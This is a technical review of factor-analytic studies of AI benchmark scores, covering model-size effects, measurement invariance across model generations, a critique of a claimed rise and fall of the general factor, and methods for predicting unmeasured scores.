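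Hardy and colleagues left the effect of model size in the scores and estimated it for each factor of their bifactor structure. In their analysis, an AI model's level on a factor depends on the logarithm of its parameter count, the kind of further training it received, and its contributor, meaning the person or organisation that submitted it. The contributor term partly accounts for near-copies, many of which come from the same contributor.

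The table below gives the estimated change in each factor when model size increases tenfold. One unit is roughly a standard deviation. Reliability shows how stable this slope is, from 0 (it varies so much that the average means little) to 1 (it is the same everywhere). The last column gives the effect of having a chat template, a fixed format for conversations that usually indicates instruction tuning.

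| Factor | Effect of tenfold size | Reliability of size effect | Effect of chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 | −0.22 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| MATH | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 | −0.66 |
| MuSR | 0.04 | 0.07 | −1.03 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| IFEval | −0.08 | 0.39 | 1.82 |

The general factor rises steadily with size, while five of the six specific factors barely change. The exception is MMLU-Pro, where larger models do better than their general ability would predict, perhaps because they can store more facts. Hardy and colleagues also describe a small negative effect of size on the MuSR factor, but their table gives a slope of 0.04 with a reliability of 0.07, which is no evidence of an effect in either direction.

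They also regressed the benchmark scores on size directly. The reliability of that slope was only 0.53, so the effect of size varied between groups of models by nearly as much as the average effect. They caution that this figure is not directly comparable to the 0.97 for the general factor because the two come from different methods.

Near-zero specific slopes mean that a larger model gains on each benchmark roughly in proportion to the benchmark's general loading. The gains would be unlikely to follow the loadings so closely if size affected six unrelated skills separately. But the general factor is estimated from the same six benchmarks, so it includes any effect that size has on all of them. The pattern would look the same whether size increased a real general ability or the general factor mostly reflected size.

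### Models that share a base

A fine-tuned model inherits its base model's size, training data and training method. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) treat the base model as a confounder, something that affects all the scores and so makes them correlate. They analysed more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Unlike an ordinary factor model, their method allows the factors to influence one another.

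An analysis that controlled for the base model found three linked factors: general problem-solving affects instruction following, which affects mathematical reasoning. Abilities are therefore still correlated among models with the same base, so differences between bases can't be the only source of the correlations.

The direction of the arrows is less certain. Jin and colleagues inferred the direction from scores because retraining many models to test it would cost too much. A link from instruction following to mathematics could also arise if some models solve problems correctly but are marked wrong for the format of their answers.

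A chain of abilities, each affecting the next, can look like a general factor. Suppose problem-solving affects instruction following with a strength of 0.7, and instruction following affects mathematics with the same strength. Neighbouring abilities then correlate at 0.7, and problem-solving correlates with mathematics at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The method used earlier for three benchmarks gives instruction following a loading of √(0.7 × 0.7 ÷ 0.49) = 1, and the other two a loading of 0.7. An analyst would report a perfect one-factor fit, but the general factor would be instruction following itself.

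### Why adjustment can remove real ability

If children aged six to twelve take a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test, their scores correlate strongly because older children do better on both. Subtracting the effect of age shows whether children who are good at vocabulary for their age are also good at arithmetic for their age. The differences this removes are still differences in ability, since older children do know more words and more arithmetic.

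Developers build larger models because size improves performance, and newer models benefit from better data and methods. As Zhu points out, adjusting for release date therefore removes real progress along with any effect of the date itself. Larger size and later release also raise scores in ways that have little to do with ability. For example, a benchmark's questions are more likely to appear in a newer model's training data.

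Scores alone can't show whether model size raises them through a real ability or directly. Suppose two benchmarks each load at 0.9 on a real ability, so they correlate at 0.81, and size explains half of the variance in that ability. Controlling for size lowers the correlation to (0.81 − 0.405) ÷ (1 − 0.405) = 0.68. Now suppose size is unrelated to the ability but raises both scores directly, for instance because larger models memorise more test questions. If size and ability each contribute 0.405 to the correlation, it is again 0.81 before the adjustment and 0.68 after it, even though the adjustment now removes an error rather than part of the ability.

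Distinguishing improved ability from memorisation takes new evidence, such as the scores of old and new models on questions written after all of them had finished training. A gain that appears only on the old questions is probably memorisation. Zhu notes that the ideal comparison would test an older and a newer model under the same conditions at the same time, which a leaderboard can't do.

The choice between adjusted and unadjusted results also depends on their use. A buyer choosing between two models released in the same month needs to know whether abilities differ among models of the same age, so the adjusted correlations are more relevant. They are also more relevant to comparisons within a single period, such as Krakauer's. The unadjusted correlations are more relevant to forecasting whether next year's models will improve at both coding and law, as long as whatever raised both in the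 past continues to do so.

### One ability, many skills or shared investment

Even after adjustment, most benchmarks correlate positively. At least three quite different causes could produce this.

The simplest explanation for correlated benchmark scores is a single underlying ability. Epoch AI's essay on "Claudiness" calls a world where this is true "deep". In such a world, developers can improve only one thing, and improving it makes their model better at every task. As evidence, Epoch AI points to early language models, which were trained on the general task of predicting the next word in web text and did well on many language tasks that had previously needed specialised systems.

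The component analysis in the same essay is compatible with such a world. Epoch AI kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, merged each model's reasoning settings, and filled in missing scores using those of similar models. The twelve most heavily weighted benchmarks in the first component all had weights between 0.19 and 0.30, although they included science questions, coding, games and computer-aided design.

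Another possible cause is overlap between tests. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued against Spearman that the mind might have a very large number of independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test uses some of them. Two tests would then correlate because they use some of the same bonds. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) traces the idea to 1914.

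Suppose there are N independent skills, each with a variance of 1, and a test score is the sum of the skills that the test uses. One test uses a random 60% of the skills and another a random 50%. On average they share 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of all the skills, so the covariance between the scores is 0.3N. The variances are 0.6N and 0.5N, and the correlation is

0.3N ÷ √(0.6N × 0.5N) = 0.55

The correlation between two tests is √p₁ × √p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of skills they use. A one-factor model therefore fits even though no single ability exists, and shares of 0.6 and 0.5 give loadings of 0.77 and 0.71. A test's loading measures how many skills it uses, and an AI model's level on the general factor measures how many skills it has and how good they are.

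Thomson's model predicts the same correlations as Spearman's. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, call the two models "statistically indistinguishable" although they give radically different pictures of the brain. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, points out that Thomson never claimed to describe how the mind physically works, and argues that his model restates Spearman's ideas from another starting point.

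Assuming many independent skills is more natural for language models, which learn from billions of separate pieces of text. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) makes a very similar assumption, that understanding a piece of text requires a fixed number of skills drawn at random from one large set. Mathematics, science, newspapers and code all use the same set. This is a premise, not a finding, but it shows how Thomson's idea could apply to AI.

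The sampling account can explain the observed correlations only if benchmarks share many skills. The average correlation of 0.79 in Zhu's table would require a typical benchmark to use about 79% of all skills, which seems too high for tests as different as graduate-level physics and customer service. Kearns's correlation of 0.48 after removing model size would require only 48%, which is more plausible because every question also requires reading and following instructions. The sampling need not be completely random. If coding tests share more skills with one another than with other tests, a coding group factor also appears.

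The remaining possibility is that developers improve many unrelated abilities at once, which Epoch AI calls the "contingent" world. Each ability takes separate work, but companies pay for all of it because customers want models that can do everything. Spending then plays the same role as the two generations in the opening example. Companies with more money and better researchers make models that are better at each task, so scores on the tasks correlate even though no ability helps another.

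Epoch AI says that examples from the history of AI fit either explanation. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. The essay notes that developers are now investing heavily in specialised data and training tasks for particular industries. They would have less reason to do so if general training were enough, although specialised training might also improve other abilities.

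The essay's main evidence for the contingent world is the second component. Benchmarks of computer use and multi-step office work had high positive weights on it, while tests of video understanding, visual reasoning and very hard mathematics had negative weights. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI interprets this as a result of Anthropic's focus on coding and multi-step tasks, which did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

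This is weak evidence, as the essay acknowledges. The second component was only slightly larger than one from random data. The five versions of Claude are not independent cases, because a company reuses data and methods between versions. Filling in missing scores from similar models may also have exaggerated the resemblance among Claude models, because the models most similar to one Claude model are often other Claude models. A small Claudiness component could also appear in a deep world, if companies improve one general ability and then add some specialised training.

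The contributor results from Hardy and colleagues are also relevant to shared investment. Differences in contributors' overall level accounted for 8.6% of the variance in scores, compared with 3.7% for differences in which benchmarks they did better on. Some contributors therefore produce models that score higher in general. Broad investment would produce this pattern, but so would a single ability that some contributors develop further than others.

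Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, extend the argument by distinguishing good performance on many tasks from a hidden property that explains it. They argue that evaluators need only the former. Their reasoning shows that broad competence doesn't imply a single ability, but it doesn't rule one out. The distinction still matters for forecasting because the three causes lead to different predictions about abilities that nobody has deliberately trained.

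### What would tell the explanations apart

A single ability, a stock of sampled skills and a developer's budget can each serve as f in the one-factor equation and produce the same correlations. More score tables of the usual kind would therefore not show which one explains them.

The explanations do differ about what happens when someone trains a model on one ability and leaves the rest alone. The two tests in the sampling example have loadings of 0.77 and 0.71 and a correlation of 0.55. If training raises the score on the first test by one standard deviation, the expected gain on the second test, which the training didn't cover, is as follows under each explanation.

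| Cause of the general factor | How the training works | Gain on the untrained test |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | Raises the ability | 0.91 |
| Many sampled skills | Raises every skill the first test uses | 0.55 |
| Shared investment | Raises only the trained ability | 0 |

If one ability underlies both tests, the gains are proportional to the loadings, so their ratio is 0.71 ÷ 0.77 = 0.91 (calculated from the unrounded loadings). If the tests sample from a set of skills, 60% of the skills in the second test are also in the first, and the gain in standard deviations equals the correlation. If the tests correlate because of shared investment, a gain on one does not transfer to the other.

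Such an experiment needs a comparison copy of the model that didn't get the added training, and a second test whose content doesn't appear in the training data. The results can also mislead, because narrow training may teach tricks that work only on the first test, which would produce no transfer even in a deep world. Researchers would need to vary the kind of training and measure several untrained abilities before drawing a conclusion.

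Some of the available data come close to this experiment. In the results from Hardy and colleagues, models with a chat template scored 1.82 higher on the instruction-following factor and slightly lower, by 0.22, on the general factor. Developers can evidently improve instruction following without improving everything else. But different people tuned these models in different ways, so other differences between the models may explain part of the effect. Instruction following might also be unusual, because IFEval checks whether an answer meets explicit requirements such as length or format, and a model may learn to meet these without learning to reason better.

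Epoch AI proposes checking whether scores on a benchmark that measures something unusual, and that no model has been trained on, correlate with general capability. This test requires no new training. If developers' investment fully explains why abilities correlate, an ability that no one has invested in should correlate little with the rest. The correlation should be clear if there is a single general ability, or if the sampling account is right and the new benchmark uses enough of the common skills.

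It is hard to know what is unusual for a model whose training data are secret. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks are more likely to become known if the best models do badly on them. If so, a collection of popular new benchmarks would contain too many that break the general pattern.

*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, a set of notes on the theory, points out that if a few common factors and random noise explain all the scores, the expected scores must lie on a low-dimensional surface, such as a line for one factor. Thomson's model does not impose this constraint when it has more skills than tests. The constraint is easier to check in language models than in people, because researchers can run the same model on the same benchmark many times and average out most of the noise. But scatter off the line would rule out only the strictest one-factor model, because stable skills specific to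 one benchmark would also cause it, whatever the source of the general factor.

The picture version of Raven's matrices mentioned earlier is a small example of the unusual tests Epoch AI has in mind. Its near-zero correlation with standard benchmarks is what we would expect in the contingent world. But with only ten models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, which includes both zero and the 0.55 correlation from the sampling example.

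## Checking whether the structure holds across model sizes, generations and training runs

Forecasters who use a factor model apply loadings estimated on existing AI models to future ones. This works only if the structure is stable, meaning that benchmarks relate to the factors in the same way in both groups. The two groups could be small and large models, last year's models and this year's, or separate training runs of one design.

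### What has to stay the same

Psychologists call this kind of stability measurement invariance. They test for it when they want to know, for example, whether a questionnaire measures the same trait in two languages. For one benchmark and one factor, with scores left in their original units, the model is

x = τ + λf + u

The intercept τ is the score we expect from an AI model whose level on the factor is 0. The other terms are the same as before. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, describes three steps, which become stricter as they go:

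- Configural invariance: the same benchmarks load on the same factors in both groups, although the loadings can differ in size.
- Metric invariance: each benchmark also has the same loading λ in both groups.
- Scalar invariance: each benchmark also has the same intercept τ in both groups.

Suppose a coding benchmark has an intercept of 50% and a loading of 10 points among older models. Developers train the next generation heavily on coding, which raises the intercept to 58% without changing the loading. Metric invariance holds, so coding scores rise with general ability f as fast as before. Scalar invariance fails because the intercept changed, and newer models reach 70% when f is 1.2 instead of 2. A forecast of which scores will rise together, based on the older models, would still hold, but a forecast of the f at which models reach 70% would be wrong.

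To test invariance, an analyst fits the factor model to both groups at once, first with separate loadings, then with equal loadings, then with equal intercepts too. A step fails if it makes the fit noticeably worse, commonly taken as a drop of more than 0.01 in the comparative fit index (CFI). With six benchmarks and one factor, equal loadings add five restrictions and equal intercepts add five more. Standardising the scores separately within each group invalidates the test, because it sets every intercept to zero and rescales every loading.

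### Comparing loadings with Tucker's coefficient

Many score tables are too small for that test, so researchers often compare two sets of loadings directly. Tucker's congruence coefficient is

φ = Σab ÷ √(Σa² × Σb²)

where a and b are a benchmark's loadings in the two groups and the sums run over all the benchmarks. It equals 1 when one set of loadings is an exact multiple of the other. By convention, values from 0.85 to 0.94 indicate a fair match, and values of 0.95 or more indicate identical factors.

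Suppose mathematics, coding, science and history load at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 among small models, and at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 among large ones. The products add up to 2.20 and each set of squares adds up to 2.30, so φ = 2.20 ÷ 2.30 = 0.96. Factors with a φ this high are conventionally treated as identical, even though the order of the loadings has reversed.

The coefficient is high here even though the loadings differ, because they are all positive and of similar size, as they nearly always are for a general factor. It can also be misleadingly high with several factors. *Plausible but Not Valid* found that random factor solutions could exceed 0.85 on a questionnaire with 17 items and three factors. Subtracting each group's average loading before comparing the groups makes differences in the loadings easier to see, and in the example it gives a coefficient of −1. Another safeguard is to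 split the models at random many times and check whether the loadings differ more between generations than between random halves.

### A narrower range of ability lowers every correlation

The effect of a restricted spread of scores, described earlier for missing data, can look like a change in structure. Take four benchmarks that each have a loading of 0.9 and a unique variance of 0.19. Any two of them correlate at 0.81, and the first component holds 86% of the total variance. Now suppose that the next generation's levels on the factor are half as spread out, and nothing else changes. The factor's contribution to each benchmark's variance drops to a quarter, from 0.81 to 0.2025, while the unique variance stays at 0.19. The correlation between two benchmarks becomes

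0.2025 ÷ (0.2025 + 0.19) = 0.52

and the first component's share falls to 64%. In the original units, the loadings and intercepts are the same as before, so the new generation would pass every step of the invariance test. An analyst who looked only at correlations or at the first component's share would conclude that the general factor had weakened.

A subgroup of models from one year or one size class will usually have a narrower range of scores than the full table. Benchmarks near their ceiling have the same effect, because the real differences between models shrink faster than the random variation in each score.

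### Did the general factor rise and fall?

Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, named for a change between generations, divides 22 AI models into four periods and analyses each period separately on the same four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (writing short programs).

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share | Second eigenvalue, as reported | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
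|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

Krakauer argues that all abilities rose together until early 2024 because every company was doing the same thing, building larger models and training them on more data. Companies then began to specialise, and some released reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the last period, a second component seemed to separate reasoning models from those that relied on recall.

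The reported second eigenvalues can't be right. The eigenvalues of a four-benchmark correlation matrix add up to 4. In the earliest period, the first eigenvalue accounts for 79% of that total, or 3.16, so the second can be at most 0.84, but the paper reports 1.24. All four reported second eigenvalues are too high by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models, probably because the software used one definition of variance to standardise the scores and another to compute the eigenvalues. Krakauer's appendix gives the lower values for the two middle periods. After the correction, only the last period has a second eigenvalue above 1, so the paper's hint of a second factor before 2023 disappears.

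The remaining hint rests on four models. Three components can account for every score in a table of four models, so even random scores would give the first component about 60% of the variance on average, compared with the reported 64%. For a table of three models, the random average is about 73%, compared with the reported 79%. Krakauer acknowledges that four models can't confirm a second factor, but there are also too few models to confirm the fall in the first component's share or its rise from the earliest period.

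That leaves the drop from 92% to 80% between the two middle periods. On a five-benchmark set that adds GPQA Diamond, with seven models in each period, the drop was from 92% to 77%. The general factor is well above chance in both periods. However, a correlation of 0.90 among eight models and one of 0.73 among seven differ by only 0.8 standard errors. Reliably detecting a fall of that size in a single pair of benchmarks would require about 56 models in each period.

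Krakauer argues that the drop reflects real divergence between models, because a period of a few months leaves little room for a trend. But the 2023–24 period lasted thirteen months and the next one six, so a trend would have raised the earlier correlations more. The range of ability may also have narrowed. With the same loadings and unique variances, shrinking the spread of ability to 55% of its earlier value would lower the average correlation from 0.90 to 0.73, and shrinking it to 29% would lower it to 0.43. On Krakauer's 0–100 scale of general ability, the 2023–24 models include Llama 2 70B Chat at 0 and GPT-4 at 58, while o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 both score 100.

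The paper's other evidence of change is no stronger. Krakauer added the models one at a time in order of release, recalculated the components at each step, and found a statistically significant change in early 2024. Each recalculation, as Krakauer notes, uses the same models as the one before plus one more, so the results drift smoothly. A test that compares them with a shuffled sequence will detect a change point in almost any smooth drift. The first component's share of the variance stayed above 90% throughout and ended at 93.3%.

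Krakauer also reports that the effective number of dimensions in the five-benchmark set rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models entered. This measure is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. But the eigenvalues for all 19 models give 1.23, which should match the 1.9 at the end of that series.

Krakauer considers a rotation of the first component the most consequential result. When DeepSeek V3 joined the five-benchmark table, the component turned by 6.4 degrees, compared with at most 0.57 degrees for any model in the four-benchmark table. Tucker's coefficient is the cosine of this angle, so the rotation corresponds to a congruence of 0.994. By comparison, the reversed loadings in the earlier example are about 17 degrees apart. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full table turned the component by 5.6 degrees, and removing GPT-4 turned it by 3.4, so the rotation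 reflects the influence of one unusual model among 19.

To look for structure beneath the general factor, Krakauer subtracted the first component from the scores and correlated what remained. The ten correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. Krakauer interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs, such as stronger knowledge but weaker coding. But the subtraction produces negative correlations because each model's five remainders, weighted by their nearly equal loadings, must add up to zero. Five quantities of equal variance that add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

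Pairs that stay positive despite this are more informative. The remaining correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the 2023–24 period to 0.13 in mid-2024, while that between GSM8K and HumanEval went from 0.41 to 0.32 over the same interval. Krakauer concludes that the broad split between reasoning and execution is stable and that the finer links depend on which models are in the table. That is plausible, but the fall from 0.92 to 0.13 is only about two standard errors, and with ten pairs to compare, a change that large would occur fairly often by chance.

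In two larger tables from 2026, Zhu's and the neuropsychological study's, the leading component or factor explained at least 75% of the variance. Neither study divided its models into periods, and both used different benchmarks from Krakauer's, so they can't show whether the share has fallen since 2023. But shares this high make it unlikely that the arrival of reasoning models reduced the general factor to near the level found in random data.

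### Small and large models

The large leaderboard studies have mostly assumed that loadings are the same at every size. Kearns, like Hardy and colleagues, allowed an AI model's size to raise or lower its level on a factor but used a single loading per benchmark for all models. Hardy and colleagues' 4,287 models would be enough to test the assumption by fitting the loadings separately in several size bands and comparing them.

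Parameter count is a poor way to define the bands, because a small recent model can be stronger than a large old one. Du, Zeng and colleagues mention that LLaMA-13B beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU. They proposed using pretraining loss instead in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text during its main phase of training, so lower is better.

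"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. It saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model partway through training) every 43 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and ran each checkpoint on twelve tests. When test scores were plotted against loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting the next token, the points for all three sizes fell on the same curve. For example, models of different sizes with a loss of 2.0 scored about the same on a trivia test. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and various amounts of training, largely followed the same curves.

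This resembles scalar invariance, with loss as the factor, because models with the same loss get the same expected score on every test regardless of size. But Du and colleagues held the training text and architecture fixed, and both differ between companies' models. Published results for Meta's LLaMA models mostly agreed, except that the 65-billion-parameter version did worse than smaller ones at the same loss early in its training. The study also covers only pretraining, so it can't show whether the pattern holds after instruction tuning or the later training that produces reasoning models.

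The same data show that loadings can't be equal for weaker and stronger models. On MMLU, GSM8K and their Chinese counterparts, every model performed at chance level until its loss fell to about 2.2. Among models that are all above that loss, MMLU scores differ only by luck, so MMLU would have a loading near zero. HellaSwag and TriviaQA would still have high loadings because scores on them improved from the beginning of training. Among stronger models, MMLU and GSM8K would have high loadings too. An analyst who sees a new factor appear among larger models should therefore check whether the smaller ones were guessing on the tests that define it.

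*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) also reports a change with model size, but in predictions of people's answers to psychological scales. The researchers gave 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the answers of 272 Taiwanese students on one scale and asked the models to predict each student's answers on six others. The larger versions reproduced the pattern of correlations between the students' scales but made the correlations stronger, even after a correction for measurement error in the human data. These correlations show how well a model has learned the structure of human psychology, not how its own abilities are related.

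### Separate training runs

A single training run can supply hundreds of rows, one for each saved checkpoint, but nearly every score improves as training goes on. If two scores both rise at every checkpoint, their rank correlation is exactly 1, even if they measure unrelated skills. In the formula used earlier for release date, if training progress explains 98% of the variance in each score and the rest correlates at only 0.1, the pooled correlation is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.982.

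In Du and colleagues' study, the rank correlation between loss and test score across checkpoints ranged from −0.80 for MMLU to −0.996 for TriviaQA and HellaSwag. These correlations show how closely each test score follows the course of training. They are not evidence that reading comprehension and trivia depend on one ability, because two unrelated skills that improved steadily during training would give the same numbers.

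A better design trains many copies of one model that differ only in their random initial weights and the order of the training data. The researcher tests every copy at the same checkpoints, subtracts the average score across copies at each checkpoint, and correlates the differences. If the copies that are ahead in coding at a given step also tend to be ahead in mathematics, something besides the amount of training links the two abilities. For a true correlation of 0.5, a standard error of 0.1 requires about 56 runs. Extra checkpoints from the same run help little because a copy that is ahead at one checkpoint is usually still ahead at the next.

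*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) compared five training runs of a 124-million-parameter model, each with different starting weights and data order. At 222 checkpoints per run, they measured the model's surprisal (negative log probability) on each of a million held-out tokens. After the first thousand steps, the surprisals from any two runs at the same checkpoint had a correlation above 0.95.

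Individual tokens also had similar learning curves across runs. A typical token's curve in one run was closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens, and some tokens had sudden jumps at similar points in every run. The time at which the models learned a token correlated at 0.84 between runs. Token frequency alone in the training text explained 76% of the variance in that timing, which means much of the agreement comes from the text the runs shared.

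These correlations are computed across tokens, whereas factor analysis correlates scores across models. They show that the same predictions are easy or hard in every run, which is closer to equal intercepts than to equal loadings. Token difficulty could match almost perfectly across five small models even if a model slightly ahead on one kind of task were no more likely to be slightly ahead on another. This similarity is also compatible with the earlier finding that some abilities appear at very different training steps in different runs, since a few abrupt abilities would hardly affect an average over a million tokens.

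Neither Chang and colleagues nor Du and colleagues fitted a factor model to their checkpoints. The main factor studies, from Burnell and colleagues onwards, used released models instead. We therefore don't yet know whether the same loadings would reappear if a developer trained the same model again.

### Do human tests keep their structure?

Applying a structure established in people to AI models, as M3GIA did, requires that structure to be invariant across two very different populations. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) points out that a test's loadings come from the population used to calibrate it, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and that a language model doesn't belong to that population.

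The most direct tests have used personality questionnaires. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared the factor structure of two established questionnaires in people and in three language models. They found no good evidence that the questionnaires measured similar traits in people and models, and suggested that the traits may not exist in the models.

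*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews several such failures. In a 2023 study by Dorner and colleagues, three language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, a bias of up to 1.5 points on the answer scale. The questionnaire's five factors did not appear, and the fit was far below acceptable levels even where the items seemed consistent with one another. Another study found that models shift their answers towards the socially desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they work through a questionnaire, and that more capable models shift more. That would break scalar invariance between generations of models as well as between models and people.

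Ability tests have correct answers, so a tendency to agree or to look good matters less. For these tests, checking for equal intercepts means checking whether the same questions are hard for people and for AI models. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* does this question by question on a chemistry test and a university entrance exam. Its method, which test designers normally use to detect bias against demographic groups, flags questions that are unusually easy or hard for one group given that group's overall ability.

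García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, examined the same question using Spain's entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They gave 839 questions to twelve model configurations, drawn from GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models. The share of human candidates who got a question right correlated at 0.40 with the share of configurations that did. Their simulation predicts a correlation of 0.63 if the models are better than people by the same margin on every question. The gap suggests that intercepts differ between people and models, although all twelve configurations answered the same 81% of questions correctly, which leaves few questions that show differences in difficulty for the models.

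Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, tested eight language models on mathematics questions where, for human learners, some concepts depend on others. The models often solved a question but failed its prerequisites, and different models had mastered largely different concepts. Most of this was not visible in ordinary accuracy scores. Two models with the same mathematics score may therefore have answered quite different questions correctly, and a factor loading that holds for the total score need not hold for any particular mathematical skill.

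## Predicting scores that have not been measured

A factor model is useful in practice if it can estimate scores that nobody has measured. It can fill in a missing score by estimating how an AI model would do on a benchmark it has not taken, when the table of scores includes similar models that have taken it. It can also forecast the scores of an AI model stronger than any in the table. Both tasks rely on relationships among existing models, but forecasting also assumes that those relationships continue beyond the observed range. A method can fill in scores accurately and still forecast poorly, and most published error figures are for filling in.

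### How to test a prediction

The way to test either kind of prediction is to hide some known scores and try to recover them. For one target benchmark, the procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the AI models at random into five groups, called folds. Set one fold aside and use the others as training models.
2. Using only the training models, standardise the scores on the other benchmarks and estimate the loadings.
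3. Calculate factor scores, which are estimates of each model's level on each factor.
4. Among the training models, regress the logit of the target score on the factor scores.
5. Apply the same standardisation, weights and regression to the held-out models, convert the predicted logits to percentages, and record the errors. Repeat until every fold has had its turn.

A factor score is a weighted sum of a model's standardised scores. With a single factor, a benchmark's weight is proportional to λ/(1 − λ²), so a benchmark with a loading of 0.9 has about three and a half times the weight of one with a loading of 0.7. In step 4, suppose the fitted equation is logit(p) = 0.4 + 1.1f₁ + 0.3f₂. A model at +1 on the first factor and −0.5 on the second has a predicted logit of 1.35, which corresponds to a score of 79%.

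Zhu re-estimates the loadings for every fold, because weights calculated from all the models would contain information about the scores to be predicted. To test forecasting, the analyst splits the models by strength or release date instead of into random folds, and fits the equations only to the weaker or older models.

The resulting error means little without simple baselines to compare it with. The crudest baseline is the benchmark's mean over the training models. Better baselines predict the score from a line fitted to the AI model's release date, its size, or its average score on the other benchmarks. A factor model has to beat the baseline that uses average score to add anything to a leaderboard's overall ranking, and it has to beat the one that uses release date to be more useful than the date alone.

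### Why a high correlation still leaves a large error

Suppose two benchmarks each load at 0.9 on the general factor and share nothing else. They correlate at 0.81, so a linear prediction of one from the other explains 0.81² = 66% of the variance. The typical error is √(1 − 0.66) = 0.59 standard deviations, or about 9 points if scores on the target benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points. If the errors are normally distributed, half of the predictions would miss by more than about 6 points.

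Using more benchmarks reduces the prediction error only to a limit. Five predictors that each load at 0.9 reduce it to 0.48 standard deviations, and eleven reduce it to 0.45. Even if the analyst knew the general factor exactly, the error would be √0.19 = 0.44, because the factor does not predict the target's unique variance. The error can fall below 0.44 only if the target shares a group factor with some of the other benchmarks.

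### Filling in a sparse table

BenchPress, the program that Zeng and Papailiopoulos built, fills in the sparse table described earlier. It converts percentages to logits, standardises each benchmark, and predicts an AI model's standardised score as

x = m + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

where m is the model's average standardised score, u₁ and u₂ are its levels on two factors, and v₁ and v₂ are the benchmark's loadings on them. The program holds the loadings fixed while it finds the best levels by regression, then holds the levels fixed while it finds the best loadings, and keeps alternating. A penalty on large values limits how much noise it fits. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the table as having two factors, but this formula gives each model three numbers, since its average comes on top of the two factors.

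To test the method, they hid some of each model's known scores and predicted them from the remaining scores, making about 20,000 predictions with each method. BenchPress had a median error of 4.63 points, compared with 10.04 for guessing the benchmark's average. The table below compares methods by median percentage error, which is the error relative to the true score. All of them used logits and predicted every hidden score.

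| Method | Median percentage error |
|---|---|
| Benchmark average | 15.6% |
| Benchmark average, shifted by the model's overall strength | 11.8% |
| One factor, with levels and loadings that can't be negative | 10.1% |
| Two factors | 8.5% |
| BenchPress (model average and two factors) | 7.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from knowing how strong a model is overall, and a smaller part comes from the additional factors. BenchPress's typical error, measured in score points, is 46% of the baseline's. If the two error distributions have the same shape, BenchPress explains about 79% of the variance. No method could remove all of the remaining error, because rerunning a model can change its score by a few points.

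Removing every benchmark in the target's own category from the table did not measurably worsen BenchPress's predictions. A strong general factor would produce this result, because it would make a coding score predictable without other coding tests. BenchPress also put pairs of models in the right order 92% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, and 84% of the time among all pairs without a tie.

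Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, to make the same predictions. For each hidden score, they gave it the target model's known scores and the results of the five most similar models. When it saw the real names of models and benchmarks, its median error was 3.50 points, lower than BenchPress's. When labels replaced the names, its error was 4.70. The names may have let it recall published results, so the lower error does not show that it reasons better from the numbers.

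### Choosing a few benchmarks to run

If scores are this predictable, a developer could run a few benchmarks and estimate the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the best few by adding one benchmark at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduced the error. The best five they found were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, the Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles. With these five, the median error over all known scores was 3.93 points. A cheaper set, which replaced three of them with a coding test and two mathematics tests, had a median error of 4.55 points.

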